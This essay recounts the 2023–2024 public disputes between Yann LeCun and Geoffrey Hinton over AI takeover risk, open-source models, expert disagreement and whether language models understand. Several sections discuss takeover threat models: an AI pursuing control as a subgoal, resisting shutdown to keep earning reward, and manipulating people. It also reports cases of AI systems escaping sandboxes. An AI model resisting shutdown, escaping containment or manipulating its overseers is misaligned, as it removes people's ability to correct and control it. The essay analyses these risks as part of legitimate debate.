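# Public exchanges between Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton over AI risk and understanding, 2023–2024

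## How two former colleagues came to disagree in public, spring and summer 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are computer scientists who helped develop neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between many simple units. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio, and journalists called the three men the "godfathers of AI". In the spring of 2023, Hinton began to warn that AI could take control from people and might wipe them out. LeCun thinks this fear is mistaken. They have argued about it on social media and in interviews, and have also disagreed over whether companies should give their models away and whether language models understand what they write. The argument continued after Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

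LeCun joined Hinton's laboratory in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher in the late 1980s and left for AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, according to the career summary in 20VC's *Yann LeCun on Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Dominate Humanity* (2023). He was not Hinton's student, though press accounts sometimes say he was. Neural networks later went out of fashion. In a published conversation, Manyika and LeCun (2026), LeCun recalls that some fifteen years earlier he, Hinton and Bengio were still trying to revive interest in them. In 2012 Hinton and two students built a model that recognised images far better than earlier programs could, as SiliconANGLE (2023) recounted, and technology companies took notice. Hinton divided the next decade between the University of Toronto and Google. LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, and by 2023 he was its chief AI scientist.

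LeCun and Hinton also shared a critic in Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for years that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) would not produce real intelligence by itself. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus describes a long public feud with LeCun that got worse in November 2022 over Galactica, a Meta language model for scientific text that the company withdrew after three days. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, he admits that he and Hinton were not known for getting along either. After ChatGPT appeared, both men moved closer to Marcus's views, but on different questions. LeCun began to list the weaknesses of language models in terms that Marcus thought he could have written himself. In May 2023, Marcus found that he and Hinton now agreed about the seriousness of AI's risks, though still not about the technical details.

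The AI systems in this debate are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. An LLM writes by predicting one word, adding it to the text so far and predicting again, which is why LeCun calls such models "autoregressive". Existential risk here means the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently deprives people of control over their future. Hinton and LeCun mostly argue about one form of it, AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back.

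Open-source AI became part of the dispute through LeCun's employer, Meta. Both men use the term to mean releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can run and modify it. Meta released more of its models this way than its large rivals did. It had meant to restrict its LLaMA model to selected researchers, but the weights soon leaked. Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported that two US senators had written to ask whether the company had been irresponsible.

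### What LeCun said about Hinton in April 2023

In March 2023 more than a thousand researchers and technologists signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Bengio signed. Neither LeCun nor Hinton did, but their reasons differed. LeCun disagreed with the letter's premise. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported Hinton's later explanation that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public before he resigned.

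In April, in a Facebook discussion with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, LeCun wrote that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability". Aaronson disagreed about both men. Bengio had signed the letter and had written that nobody could be certain such tools would never have catastrophic uses. Hinton had said in a widely shared video that it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity, and had offered no reassurance that the chance was tiny.

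LeCun had started with a claim about the probability of extinction, but his reply, which seems to be about Bengio, defended a claim about how fast AI would advance. He granted a worry about catastrophic disruption of political, economic and environmental systems, but doubted that the worry extended to a "Yuddite-style" hard takeoff. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, too fast for anyone to react. "Yuddite" is a pun on the Luddites and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Someone can reject the hard takeoff and still think extinction fairly likely, since people might also lose control of AI slowly.

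LeCun had some basis for his account of Hinton's views. The "not inconceivable" remark comes from a CBS interview of March 2023. Asked for the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, Hinton joked that it was somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, then said it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say. He also said that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, where until recently he had expected 20 to 50. Much of his worry in the interview was about politics and what Vladimir Putin would do with autonomous weapons. Hinton did not sound like Yudkowsky, but LeCun attributed to him a probability that he had declined to give.

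Hinton gave Google notice in April 2023, as SiliconANGLE reported, and the news came out on 1 May. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted "very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). In a later interview quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people. Lazarus interviewed him for *The Spectator* on the day the news broke, and the version in *The Spectator Australia* includes the remark most relevant to LeCun's claim. Hinton said he had always more or less ignored the existential threat, and added, "Now I think there's a significant chance of that."

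On 30 May Hinton signed a public statement that called, in a single sentence, for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from A.I." as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* puts Hinton and Bengio at the top of the list. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* confirms both names and adds that no leaders from Meta had signed.

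LeCun's description fitted an earlier Hinton, who by his own account had ignored the threat. It was already doubtful when LeCun wrote it, and it was wrong by the first days of May. LeCun may have been relying on old conversations, and he could hardly have known what Hinton was holding back while still employed by Google. Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* later quoted Hinton putting the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%.

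### LeCun's answers, May and June 2023

LeCun first responded to Hinton's new views in May, in a comment to *MIT Technology Review* that AI Business quoted. He disagreed "completely" with the idea that machines would dominate people simply because they were smarter. Even among humans, he said, the smartest are not the most dominant, and there are many examples in politics and business.

LeCun's phrase "preposterously ridiculous", the one that stuck, dates from June, but reporters differ on what he was describing. In *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), which covers a Meta press event in Paris on 13 June, it is the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity. In the *MIT Technology Review* article *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* (2023), it is the idea that a superintelligent system will take over the world. Kahn, who attended the Paris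 event, reported more narrowly that LeCun called it "just preposterous" that people would stumble into superintelligence by accident and that it would escape before they realised what had happened. That scenario is close to the hard takeoff he had dismissed in April. LeCun also rejects the broader claim, and answered with a flat no when asked whether AI will take over the world. But his scorn seems directed mainly at the sudden version, and Hinton's fear does not depend on suddenness.

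LeCun explained most clearly why he rejected fears of an AI takeover in an interview that The Hub recorded in Toronto before a public debate on 22 June. He argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans have no such desire, he said, and machines need not have it either, since engineers will build them to be subservient. In Paris, he had called the takeover fear "a projection of human nature on machines".

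He also argued that superintelligence would arrive gradually rather than all at once. Engineers would first build systems considerably less intelligent than people and run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) where they could be switched off. They would then make the systems smarter step by step, and stop if one turned out to be unsafe. As a precedent, he cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets of the 1950s, which people had considered promising but dropped because they were too dangerous. He compared demanding proof of safety now to asking someone in 1930 to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had built one.

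LeCun said very little of this to Hinton, or even about him. In Paris, reporters drew the contrast between the two men. Taylor set LeCun's optimism beside Hinton's "nightmare scenario". Kahn wrote that LeCun had suggested Hinton and Bengio were perhaps guilty of a failure of imagination, but Kahn was paraphrasing and did not quote LeCun on either man. In the *MIT Technology Review* article, the "stark opposition" between LeCun and the other two is the journalist's phrase.

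In the Toronto interview, by contrast, Rudyard Griffiths asked LeCun about Hinton by name. LeCun called Hinton an old friend who had gone through "some sort of epiphany" two or three months earlier. He said Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years off, now thought it was perhaps 20, and so had started to worry about consequences he had not considered before. "So I disagree with him," LeCun said. This is a decent summary of Hinton's change of mind, but it overstates his earlier estimate, which Hinton himself gave in the *New York Times* as 30 to 50 years or even longer. The timing is more awkward for LeCun, because two or three months before 22 June is late March to late April, about when he was assuring Aaronson that Hinton saw no significant probability of extinction.

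### The two cases on takeover

Hinton had given his main reason seven weeks earlier, on 2 May, in a radio interview that Deseret News reported. He said he knew of "very few examples of more intelligent things controlled by less intelligent things". He was not replying to LeCun, and LeCun was not replying to this remark in June, but their positions conflict.

Hinton's observation is only suggestive, because it generalises from a small and mostly biological set of cases to machines that people design. LeCun offered a counterexample on Twitter, without addressing it to Hinton, that political, business and military leaders routinely direct advisers smarter than themselves. Harrison Dupré quotes the posts in *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*. The example shows that a difference in intelligence need not determine who is in charge. It is a weaker guide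 to superintelligence, because a president and an adviser belong to the same species, the gap in intelligence between them is modest, and many laws and institutions constrain the adviser.

Hinton has the stronger argument about drives. In his account of takeover, an AI system doesn't need a lust for power. A system that pursues a long task has to set itself intermediate goals, and some of these are useful whatever the task is. He told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, that there is "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control". A machine built to maximise some reward might resist being switched off simply because it collects more reward while it is running. The example of orangutans isn't relevant to this argument. LeCun can still answer, as he did in the Twitter posts, that engineers will build in a drive to submit. But Hinton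 told Rothman that nobody knows how to keep such systems from ever wanting control. LeCun partly agreed in Toronto, where he said he had a potential solution but nobody had built it, "so we don't know if it works". A minute later he said that he had a solution and was therefore not worried.

The off switch has a similar weakness, because it protects people only as long as someone is willing to use it. At a conference at MIT on 3 May, Hinton said that AI systems will have read every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote, and will know how to manipulate people. Fortune reported him as saying that even without direct access to any levers, "they can certainly get us to pull levers".

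LeCun's assurance that people will stop if AI proves unsafe also assumes that everyone will stop. Hinton doubted this, telling the radio programme that nuclear tests can be verified from outside but secret AI research would be almost impossible to detect. LeCun's own example of Project Orion, the American plan for a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, supports Hinton's point. The project ended in part because the 1963 test-ban treaty prohibited such explosions in space, and governments could check compliance. LeCun's turbojet comparison also has a problem, because engineers made jet travel safe partly by studying crashes, and that works only if the first serious failure leaves someone to study it. LeCun may be right to expect early failures to be small and visible, but this is disputed.

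Hinton and LeCun were closer on what laboratories should do than the headlines suggested. Hinton opposed a pause in May 2023, partly because nobody could police one and partly because, he said, researchers had to develop these systems to find out what the problems were, and LeCun could have made the same argument.

In May 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun still called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive". Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) quotes him on high-school students who are depressed because they believe them. He had made much the same complaint to Yudkowsky in April 2023. Such distress may be a good reason to speak carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the fears are correct.

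In Toronto, LeCun called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe" and said that if scaling them up did lead to human-level intelligence, the resulting systems would be unsafe too. He was calm because he thought scaling would not get there, and he bet that autoregressive LLMs would be replaced within five years by controllable systems that could reason and plan. Hinton had changed his mind because of these same models. He told *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, although LLMs had at most a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion, so perhaps it had a better learning algorithm than people do. LeCun's bet runs until the middle of 2028, and in late 2026 the leading companies still sell autoregressive models.

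## October 2023: open-source AI, nuclear weapons and who gains from fear

Until the autumn of 2023, LeCun and Hinton argued mostly through reporters. In the last days of October they began answering each other directly on X (formerly Twitter), and their argument expanded from AI takeover to include open-source AI.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and Britain opened an international AI Safety Summit two days later. That week Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source, Business Insider reported.

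### The posts about motives

LeCun started the quarrel on the weekend of 28–29 October, in a long reply to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped write the March letter asking for a pause. The text survives in a forum thread, *Regulate Us!*. LeCun accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to protect a company from competitors. He wrote that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research. He argued that if the lobbyists succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, and he expected Tegmark to agree that this would be a catastrophe.

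Tegmark again asked LeCun why he thought AI would not kill everyone. According to LeCun, Tegmark also said that existential risk had nothing to do with open source. That claim is half right. The merits of open source are not evidence of whether AI could kill people, but how dangerous a model is matters a great deal to whether a company should release it as open source.

LeCun responded to Ng's interview by posting that "at least *one* Big Tech company", meaning Meta, was open-sourcing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". According to VentureBeat, he then added that lying was "a big word that I haven't used", though his post had implied that other companies were lying. He thought some technology leaders were genuinely worried but wrong, and that they had a superiority complex which let them trust only themselves with AI. In another post he said he knew that Hassabis, at least,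 was sincere.

Hinton replied to Ng on 31 October in a post that SiliconANGLE quoted the same day. He wrote that Ng was claiming that the idea of AI making people extinct was "a big-tech conspiracy", and he offered a "datapoint" that did not fit this claim: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

LeCun replied directly to Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to lock up AI research and protect their own companies by banning "open research, open-source code, and open-access models". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) printed both posts on 1 November.

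### Who gains, and whether it matters

Hinton's resignation shows that at least one prominent person who feared extinction was not saying so on an employer's behalf. It doesn't refute Ng's accusation, which was against companies and lobbyists and did not name Hinton. By saying "inadvertently", LeCun grants that Hinton was honest but objects that lobbyists can use a sincere warning as easily as a cynical one. LeCun is right about that, but Hinton's warning may still be correct.

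A person who gains from a belief may still be right, so their interest is a reason to give their word less weight and look at the evidence instead. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, for example, but fire is a real danger. The same caution applies to LeCun, whose employer gave its models away and stood to lose from any rule against doing so.

Others went further than LeCun on motives. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called the extinction fear a "quasi-religious ideology" that large companies were using to promote their products. In a later letter, *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Ng wrote that some entrepreneurs play up the danger to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. This is plausible about some companies, but it explains very little about Hinton, who had resigned, or Bengio,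 an academic. About a week before the quarrel, the two of them and 22 other experts had proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which would have been expensive for the companies they were supposedly helping.

Bengio responded on 2 November in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). He said LeCun was claiming there was no problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows", and that it was dangerous to make such claims without strong evidence. Bengio also called concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk, and wanted governments to listen to independent voices as well as to technology companies. He shared LeCun's fear of a few firms controlling AI, but LeCun ranked it first because he did not think extinction was a live possibility.

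Evidence about how AI systems behave is more useful here than evidence about motives. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that Hinton, appearing with Ng at a Las Vegas conference in August 2026, pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping sandboxes at prominent companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of such incidents. LeCun's June 2023 plan for building superintelligence safely had relied on sandboxes.

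### Whether the rules favoured big companies

Biden's order was an early chance to test LeCun and Ng's prediction about regulation. If companies were using fear to capture the regulators, the rules should have burdened their smaller and more open competitors.

On its face the order did little of that. It told developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), but it did not require a licence. No company had yet trained a model that large, and open-source projects were far below the threshold. *Reactions to the Executive Order* (Mowshowitz, 2023) collected responses from all sides. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who favour openness, thought the order was, on balance, good news for their side. Bindu Reddy, who runs an AI company and disliked the order, thought that if anything it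 was bad for OpenAI.

Ng conceded that the order was not yet stifling start-ups or open source, but he thought it was a step towards doing so. He argued that a threshold based on the amount of computation will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper ("Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch"), and that governments tend to add to reporting requirements over time. His harshest words that week were about licences for AI work, which the order left out. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* quotes him calling them a "massively, colossally dumb idea".

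Ng's worry about creeping regulation is reasonable, and Mowshowitz, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, said he shared it in most other fields. But the worry is about later rules, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could see whether its requirements would grow. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, which commented on a later White House order, Ng again described years of intense lobbying for regulatory capture or to suppress open source.

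LeCun's claim that some people wanted to ban open models was better supported. Mowshowitz wrote that if no open model above some level of capability could pass a safety test, there should be no open models above that level. He held this view because he feared the models, and he had no AI company to protect. That makes the policy harder to dismiss as regulatory capture, though a large company might still profit from it.

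### Skynet and the bomb

After his first reply to Tegmark, LeCun had asked his followers whether Skynet could have taken over if it had been open source, since so many doom scenarios sounded like science fiction. Skynet is the military AI in the *Terminator* films that turns on humanity. LeCun presumably meant that if everyone has the same technology, no single system can get far enough ahead to dominate. In the film, however, Skynet is dangerous because it controls the weapons, and copies of its code on other people's computers would not have controlled any.

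Hinton replied sarcastically, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." He added that the good guys would always have the bigger weapons, "so it should all be OK". Jain (2023), in *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too*, reported the exchange on the morning of 1 November. In Benzinga's fuller version, LeCun answered that "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities", and that he did not see how the analogy was relevant.

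Hinton used the example of nuclear weapons to challenge two principles, not to say that a language model is like a bomb. In his first sentence, he took the principle that openness makes a technology safer and applied it to a case where it is plainly false. In his second, he did the same with the principle that well-meaning people will stay ahead. If both principles fail for nuclear weapons, LeCun has to explain why they hold for AI.

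LeCun's reply appeals to the technology's purpose, which is a weak argument because someone who downloads a model need not share its designer's purpose. He seems to have had the reply ready, since he had given much the same one earlier in October to someone else who was tired of the nuclear comparison. He also kept using it afterward. TMTPost's *Meta AI Chief Says Artificial Intelligence is Not a Nuclear Bomb* reports that he told an interviewer Hinton was wrong because AI "is not meant to kill people".

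Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, made the point better in ITPro Today's *AI vs. Nuclear Weapons*. She argues that a nuclear weapon is one application of a wider technology, while AI can be applied in many ways. In her view, AI should be compared with nuclear technology as a whole, including reactors and medical isotopes. But governments closely control enriched uranium even when it is only meant for generating electricity, so her comparison is still consistent with some of the caution Hinton wanted.

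The comparison is most useful for thinking about release. Someone with a published bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to get, whereas published weights are the working model, and anyone with suitable computers can run it. A developer who discovers a danger in a closed model can withdraw or correct it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, as Meta found when LLaMA leaked.

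Open release is also a problem for LeCun's own account of safety. He told Tegmark that powerful AI systems would be controllable because their builders would give them objectives, including guardrails. But anyone who has the weights can retrain the model and change those objectives. LeCun wanted governments to regulate products and leave research alone. Mowshowitz objected that this cannot work for open models, since someone will eventually do whatever a modified model makes possible. Policing every use would take far more surveillance than monitoring a few large training runs. Jim Fan of Nvidia gave a good counterexample to monitoring only the large runs: a small image-recognition model, an ethnicity classifier and a gun mounted on a robot dog would make a killing machine with a tiny fraction of the computing. Such a weapon would be horrible, but it would kill people locally and could not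 take over the world.

LeCun's answer to misuse was that defenders will have AI too. In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, Perrigo asked him what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate programmed that goal into an AI. "It's my good AI against your bad AI," LeCun said, and compared the good ones to police and armies. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which open-source AI would take away. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. Perrigo asked whether that was going well, and LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to North Americans than AI. That may have been true, but it didn't address whether the defence would work.

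LeCun argued that autumn that an AI useful to attackers is useful to defenders too, but whether that defence would work depends on the kind of attack. His case is stronger for software than Hinton's joke implies, because an AI that finds security holes helps the software's owner as well as the attacker, whereas one atomic bomb cannot intercept another. It is weaker for biological weapons, because a new pathogen can spread faster than people can make and distribute a vaccine. On those, LeCun argued that a language model saves little time over a search engine and that the laboratory work is the hard part. Katie Link, who works on health at the AI company Hugging Face, said much the same in Mowshowitz's collection. This is a sensible point about the models of 2023, but it may not hold for later ones, and a released model stays available while other tools improve.

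Defence also takes time, and if one system could leap far ahead of the rest, the good AIs would arrive too late. LeCun did not believe in such leaps, and in a post that DailyAI quotes he called the "hard take-off" a myth. His case for openness therefore rests partly on the same forecast of gradual progress as his case against takeover, and if that forecast is wrong, it would weaken both arguments.

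Concentrated power is the best reason to reject Hinton's nuclear comparison. Most people are content for only a few governments to have nuclear weapons, because ordinary people have no use for them. LeCun expected AI systems to become the store of all human knowledge and culture. If so, a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet", as he put it to Tegmark. He wanted open platforms that people everywhere could contribute to, much as they do to Wikipedia. Open weights would help, because universities and small countries could adapt models they could never afford to train. But they would still depend on the company that pays for the next model, which could decide not to release it.

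These considerations favour releasing models whose worst uses people can defend against, and holding back any model whose worst use would be both catastrophic and hard to stop. Bengio had said that current systems were nowhere near posing an existential risk, so by this standard LeCun had the stronger argument about the models Meta was giving away in 2023. Hinton has the stronger argument about a model that could help someone kill millions. They disagreed about how soon such a model might come.

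In 2023 LeCun told Hinton that he was inadvertently helping the enemies of open models. Balakrishnan and McIntyre report in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* that Hinton later called for a ban on open-source models himself. He kept the nuclear comparison, saying that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the American chain of electronics shops. He thought too much money was at stake for anyone to slow AI down, so the ban was meant to limit who could get hold of it.

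LeCun has since come to prefer comparing AI to the printing press. He did so in a keynote at the UN's Open Source Week, where he also spoke of "medieval obscurantism" (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). The comparison fits his worry about who controls knowledge. It is less useful for addressing Hinton's worry about takeover by systems that act for themselves, because a printing press does nothing until someone sets the type.

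### The jokes and the photograph

Both men were sarcastic. During the same days, LeCun shared another user's post on "the psychology of AI alarmists", which called Hinton an "Ultra-leftist, world-class eccentric" and Bengio a "Hopelessly naive idealist". He wrote that he had a terrible confession to make: "I giggled."

LeCun had also posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, with a caption saying that "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends". VentureBeat presented it as a sign that the friendship had survived the quarrel, and mentioned that Ng had shared a picture from a party for Hinton's retirement from Google. But the sequence of LeCun's posts shows that he shared the photograph before the quarrel began, well before his reply to Tegmark and the giggling.

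## November 2023: whose judgement counts, and whether language models understand

About a month after LeCun posted the photograph, he and Hinton were arguing on X again. OpenAI's board had just dismissed Sam Altman and taken him back, and the European Union was negotiating the final text of its AI Act. Ng, Tegmark and Cédric O, a former French minister then working for the AI company Mistral, joined in. Marcus wrote in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that they were fighting over how to regulate AI and whether deep learning understands anything. Hinton and LeCun also had a more personal quarrel over how far an expert should trust his own judgement when other experts disagree with him.

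### The "miniscule" post

Around 27 November, Hinton wrote that LeCun thought the risk of an AI takeover was "miniscule" (his spelling). Hinton said this meant LeCun put a lot of weight on his own opinion and almost none on those of many other equally qualified experts. LeCun replied that those experts were starting from wrong assumptions.

Hinton's post is about what LeCun should conclude from the fact that Bengio, Hinton and others with similar records think the risk is serious. It contains no argument about AI itself. Suppose two equally good doctors read the same scan, and only one sees a tumour. Neither has any special reason to think the other made the mistake, so both should become less sure. The strongest version of this idea, which philosophers call the equal weight view, is that a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as their own.

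Hinton's point holds even with a weaker assumption. If LeCun thought there was even a 10% chance that the people who put the risk at 10% were right, his own estimate would have to be at least 1%. To keep it at one in ten thousand, he would have to think there was less than one chance in a thousand that they were right, which is a lot of confidence to have about a technology that does not exist yet.

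In June, Hinton had already told Ng that he hoped researchers could agree on the main threats, since policymakers would be asking them for technical advice. He said that when researchers hold diverse opinions, other people can pick the ones that suit them. Analytics India Magazine reported the conversation in *Geoffrey Hinton Raises Concerns Over Profit-Driven AI Development, Urges Caution*.

LeCun's reply is reasonable in principle. Ten experts are more reliable than one only if they could have gone wrong separately. If the errors of *n* experts all have a correlation of *r* with one another, their average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. For a hundred experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. So if everyone who fears a takeover relies on the same premise, their number adds little support beyond the premise itself.

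But LeCun still has to show that the premise is wrong, and for that he returns to the arguments about drives and gradual progress that he had been making since the spring. *Munk AI debate*, an essay on his public debate in Toronto that June, suggests that the premise that matters most is LeCun's belief that he knows, at least in outline, how to make a human-level AI subservient. It argues that his design would instead produce AIs that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. If that is the real disagreement, LeCun is the one relying on an untested assumption, as he had partly admitted in Toronto.

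LeCun's reply also weakens his own side's case, because people who agree with him may share assumptions too, such as the belief that progress will be slow enough to correct mistakes. In an October post, preserved in a collection on Hugging Face, he had appealed to the opinion of the "vast" majority of AI scientists and engineers, himself included. He had also called on a "heretofore silent majority" who did not believe in extinction scenarios to speak up.

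Hinton's phrase "equally qualified" is also a problem because it isn't obvious what qualifies anyone to judge AI risk. Hinton and LeCun know a great deal about how to make neural networks learn, but neither has a record of forecasting how a society would cope with machines more capable than itself. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, an essay on how much their opinions should count, notes that Hinton and Bengio gave credibility to people who worry about AI alignment, whom critics had long faulted for having few machine-learning experts on their side. Their support answers that criticism, but it does not make either man an authority on AI takeover.

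### Averaging the experts

Someone who accepts Hinton's principle still has to decide how to combine the opinions, and the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert puts the risk at 50% and another at 0.01%. The average is about 25%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of their odds. The odds are 1 to 1 and 1 to 9,999, and the square root of 1 × 1/9,999 is about 1/100, or a probability of about 1%.

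The size of the smaller number hardly affects the plain average. If the second expert had said one in a million, the average would still be 25%, but the geometric mean would be 0.1%. The plain average makes sense if one of the two experts is right and nobody can tell which, while the geometric mean makes more sense if both are interpreting the same evidence with some random error. It isn't clear which describes Hinton and LeCun.

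Both methods raise the optimist's estimate at least a hundredfold, so Hinton has a point. But the second also lowers the pessimist's estimate from 50% to 1%, which is just as large a change in the odds.

Hinton may be making an adjustment of this kind. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that Hinton's "independent personal assessment" puts the odds of AI killing everyone above 50%. The figures he usually gives in public are lower. The 10% to 20% in Fortune was for an AI takeover, and The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* gives the same range for human extinction within three decades. Digital Watch's session summary, *Are we creating alien beings?*, gives a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years.

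The word "independent" suggests that the higher figure is Hinton's estimate before he takes his colleagues' views into account, and that the lower ones are his estimates afterwards. This is an inference, and the time limits could explain part of the gap, since a disaster has more time to happen if there is no deadline. But if he is deferring to colleagues, he is giving their views a lot of weight. Averaging 50% equally with an estimate of zero gives 25%, so to reach 15% this way he would have to give his own opinion less than a third of the weight.

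If Anyone Builds It takes the disagreement as evidence that the field is immature and that its engineers are growing machines they do not understand. Practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a nuclear war could be a global catastrophe, whereas the three Turing Award winners split two to one over AI. The site admits that this does not prove the book's thesis. The argument works best against anyone who claims to be nearly certain, because in an immature field confident pessimists deserve as much suspicion as confident optimists.

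### What each man means by understanding

In the same days, the two men had a more polite exchange about whether LLMs understand what they write. Marcus dates it to 25 November in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*. Someone who shared the exchange on an engineering forum summed it up fairly in *Disagreement on LLMs*: LeCun thinks the models mostly regurgitate what they were trained on, and Hinton thinks something deeper is going on. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) had already surveyed this debate among researchers in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and called it "heated". Melanie Mitchell had been LeCun's partner in the Toronto debate.

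Hinton gave a public lecture in Toronto on 27 October on whether language models understand, reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. He had explained his reasoning to Ng in June. An LLM converts each word into features, which are numbers that capture aspects of the word's meaning and use. The features of all the words in a passage affect one another, and the model uses the result to predict which word is likely to come next. It does not store its training text and look things up in it. Hinton thinks this goes well beyond counting which words appear together. He believes that predicting words in this way is understanding, and that brains do something similar.

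His account of how the models work is sound. His last step, calling this "understanding", is partly a choice of words, and a critic can accept everything before it and still want to reserve the word for something more.

Ng, who agreed with Hinton, offered some evidence in *Does AI Understand the World?* He cited a study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the eight-by-eight board. The model learned to predict moves fairly well, and when the researchers examined the activity of its internal units, they found a representation of the current position and the legal moves. The model had therefore learned something about the game itself, which is good evidence against the claim that language models can only parrot text. It is weaker evidence about the ordinary world, which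 lacks the fixed rules and small board of Othello. Ng himself said that whether a model understands is a philosophical question, because there was no agreed scientific test for understanding.

LeCun argued mostly by listing LLM failures in posts that autumn, which another collection on Hugging Face preserves. In one popular post, he wrote that LLMs had trained on 20,000 years' worth of human reading and still had not grasped that if A is B, then B is A. For example, a model that had learned the name of a celebrity's mother often could not name that woman's famous child. He warned readers not to confuse reasoning with "approximate retrieval", in which a model finds something similar in its training data and adapts it. He also wrote "Beware of testing on the training set" when he shared a report about GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The model had supposedly solved a well-known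 picture puzzle, a grid of chihuahuas and blueberry muffins that look alike, but it did badly when someone rearranged the same pictures.

The muffin example supports him well, because rearranging the pictures makes the puzzle no harder for anyone who can see what is in them. The A-and-B example is less clear, because it shows that a model stores facts in one direction, but the same model can usually reverse a statement in its prompt.

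The list reflected a view about language. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning had published a paper that autumn disputing the idea that all knowledge can be put into words. LeCun called language an "imperfect, incomplete, and low-bandwidth" way of transmitting thoughts. On this view, a system trained only on text would miss most of what people know about the physical world. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, fifty times as much as the 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes of text used to train an LLM.

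LeCun's own later figures weaken that comparison, because they give the child and the LLM the same amount of data, about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes each. Thoughtful Technologist's *do llms understand summary of panel* reports these figures from a public discussion with Adam Brown of Google DeepMind, which makiuto's *Do LLMs Understand?* (2025) dates to December 2025. LeCun could still argue that the child needs only four years, and that sight carries a different kind of information from text. But people born blind receive none of that visual data and still understand the world well, though they do have touch and movement, which a text model lacks.

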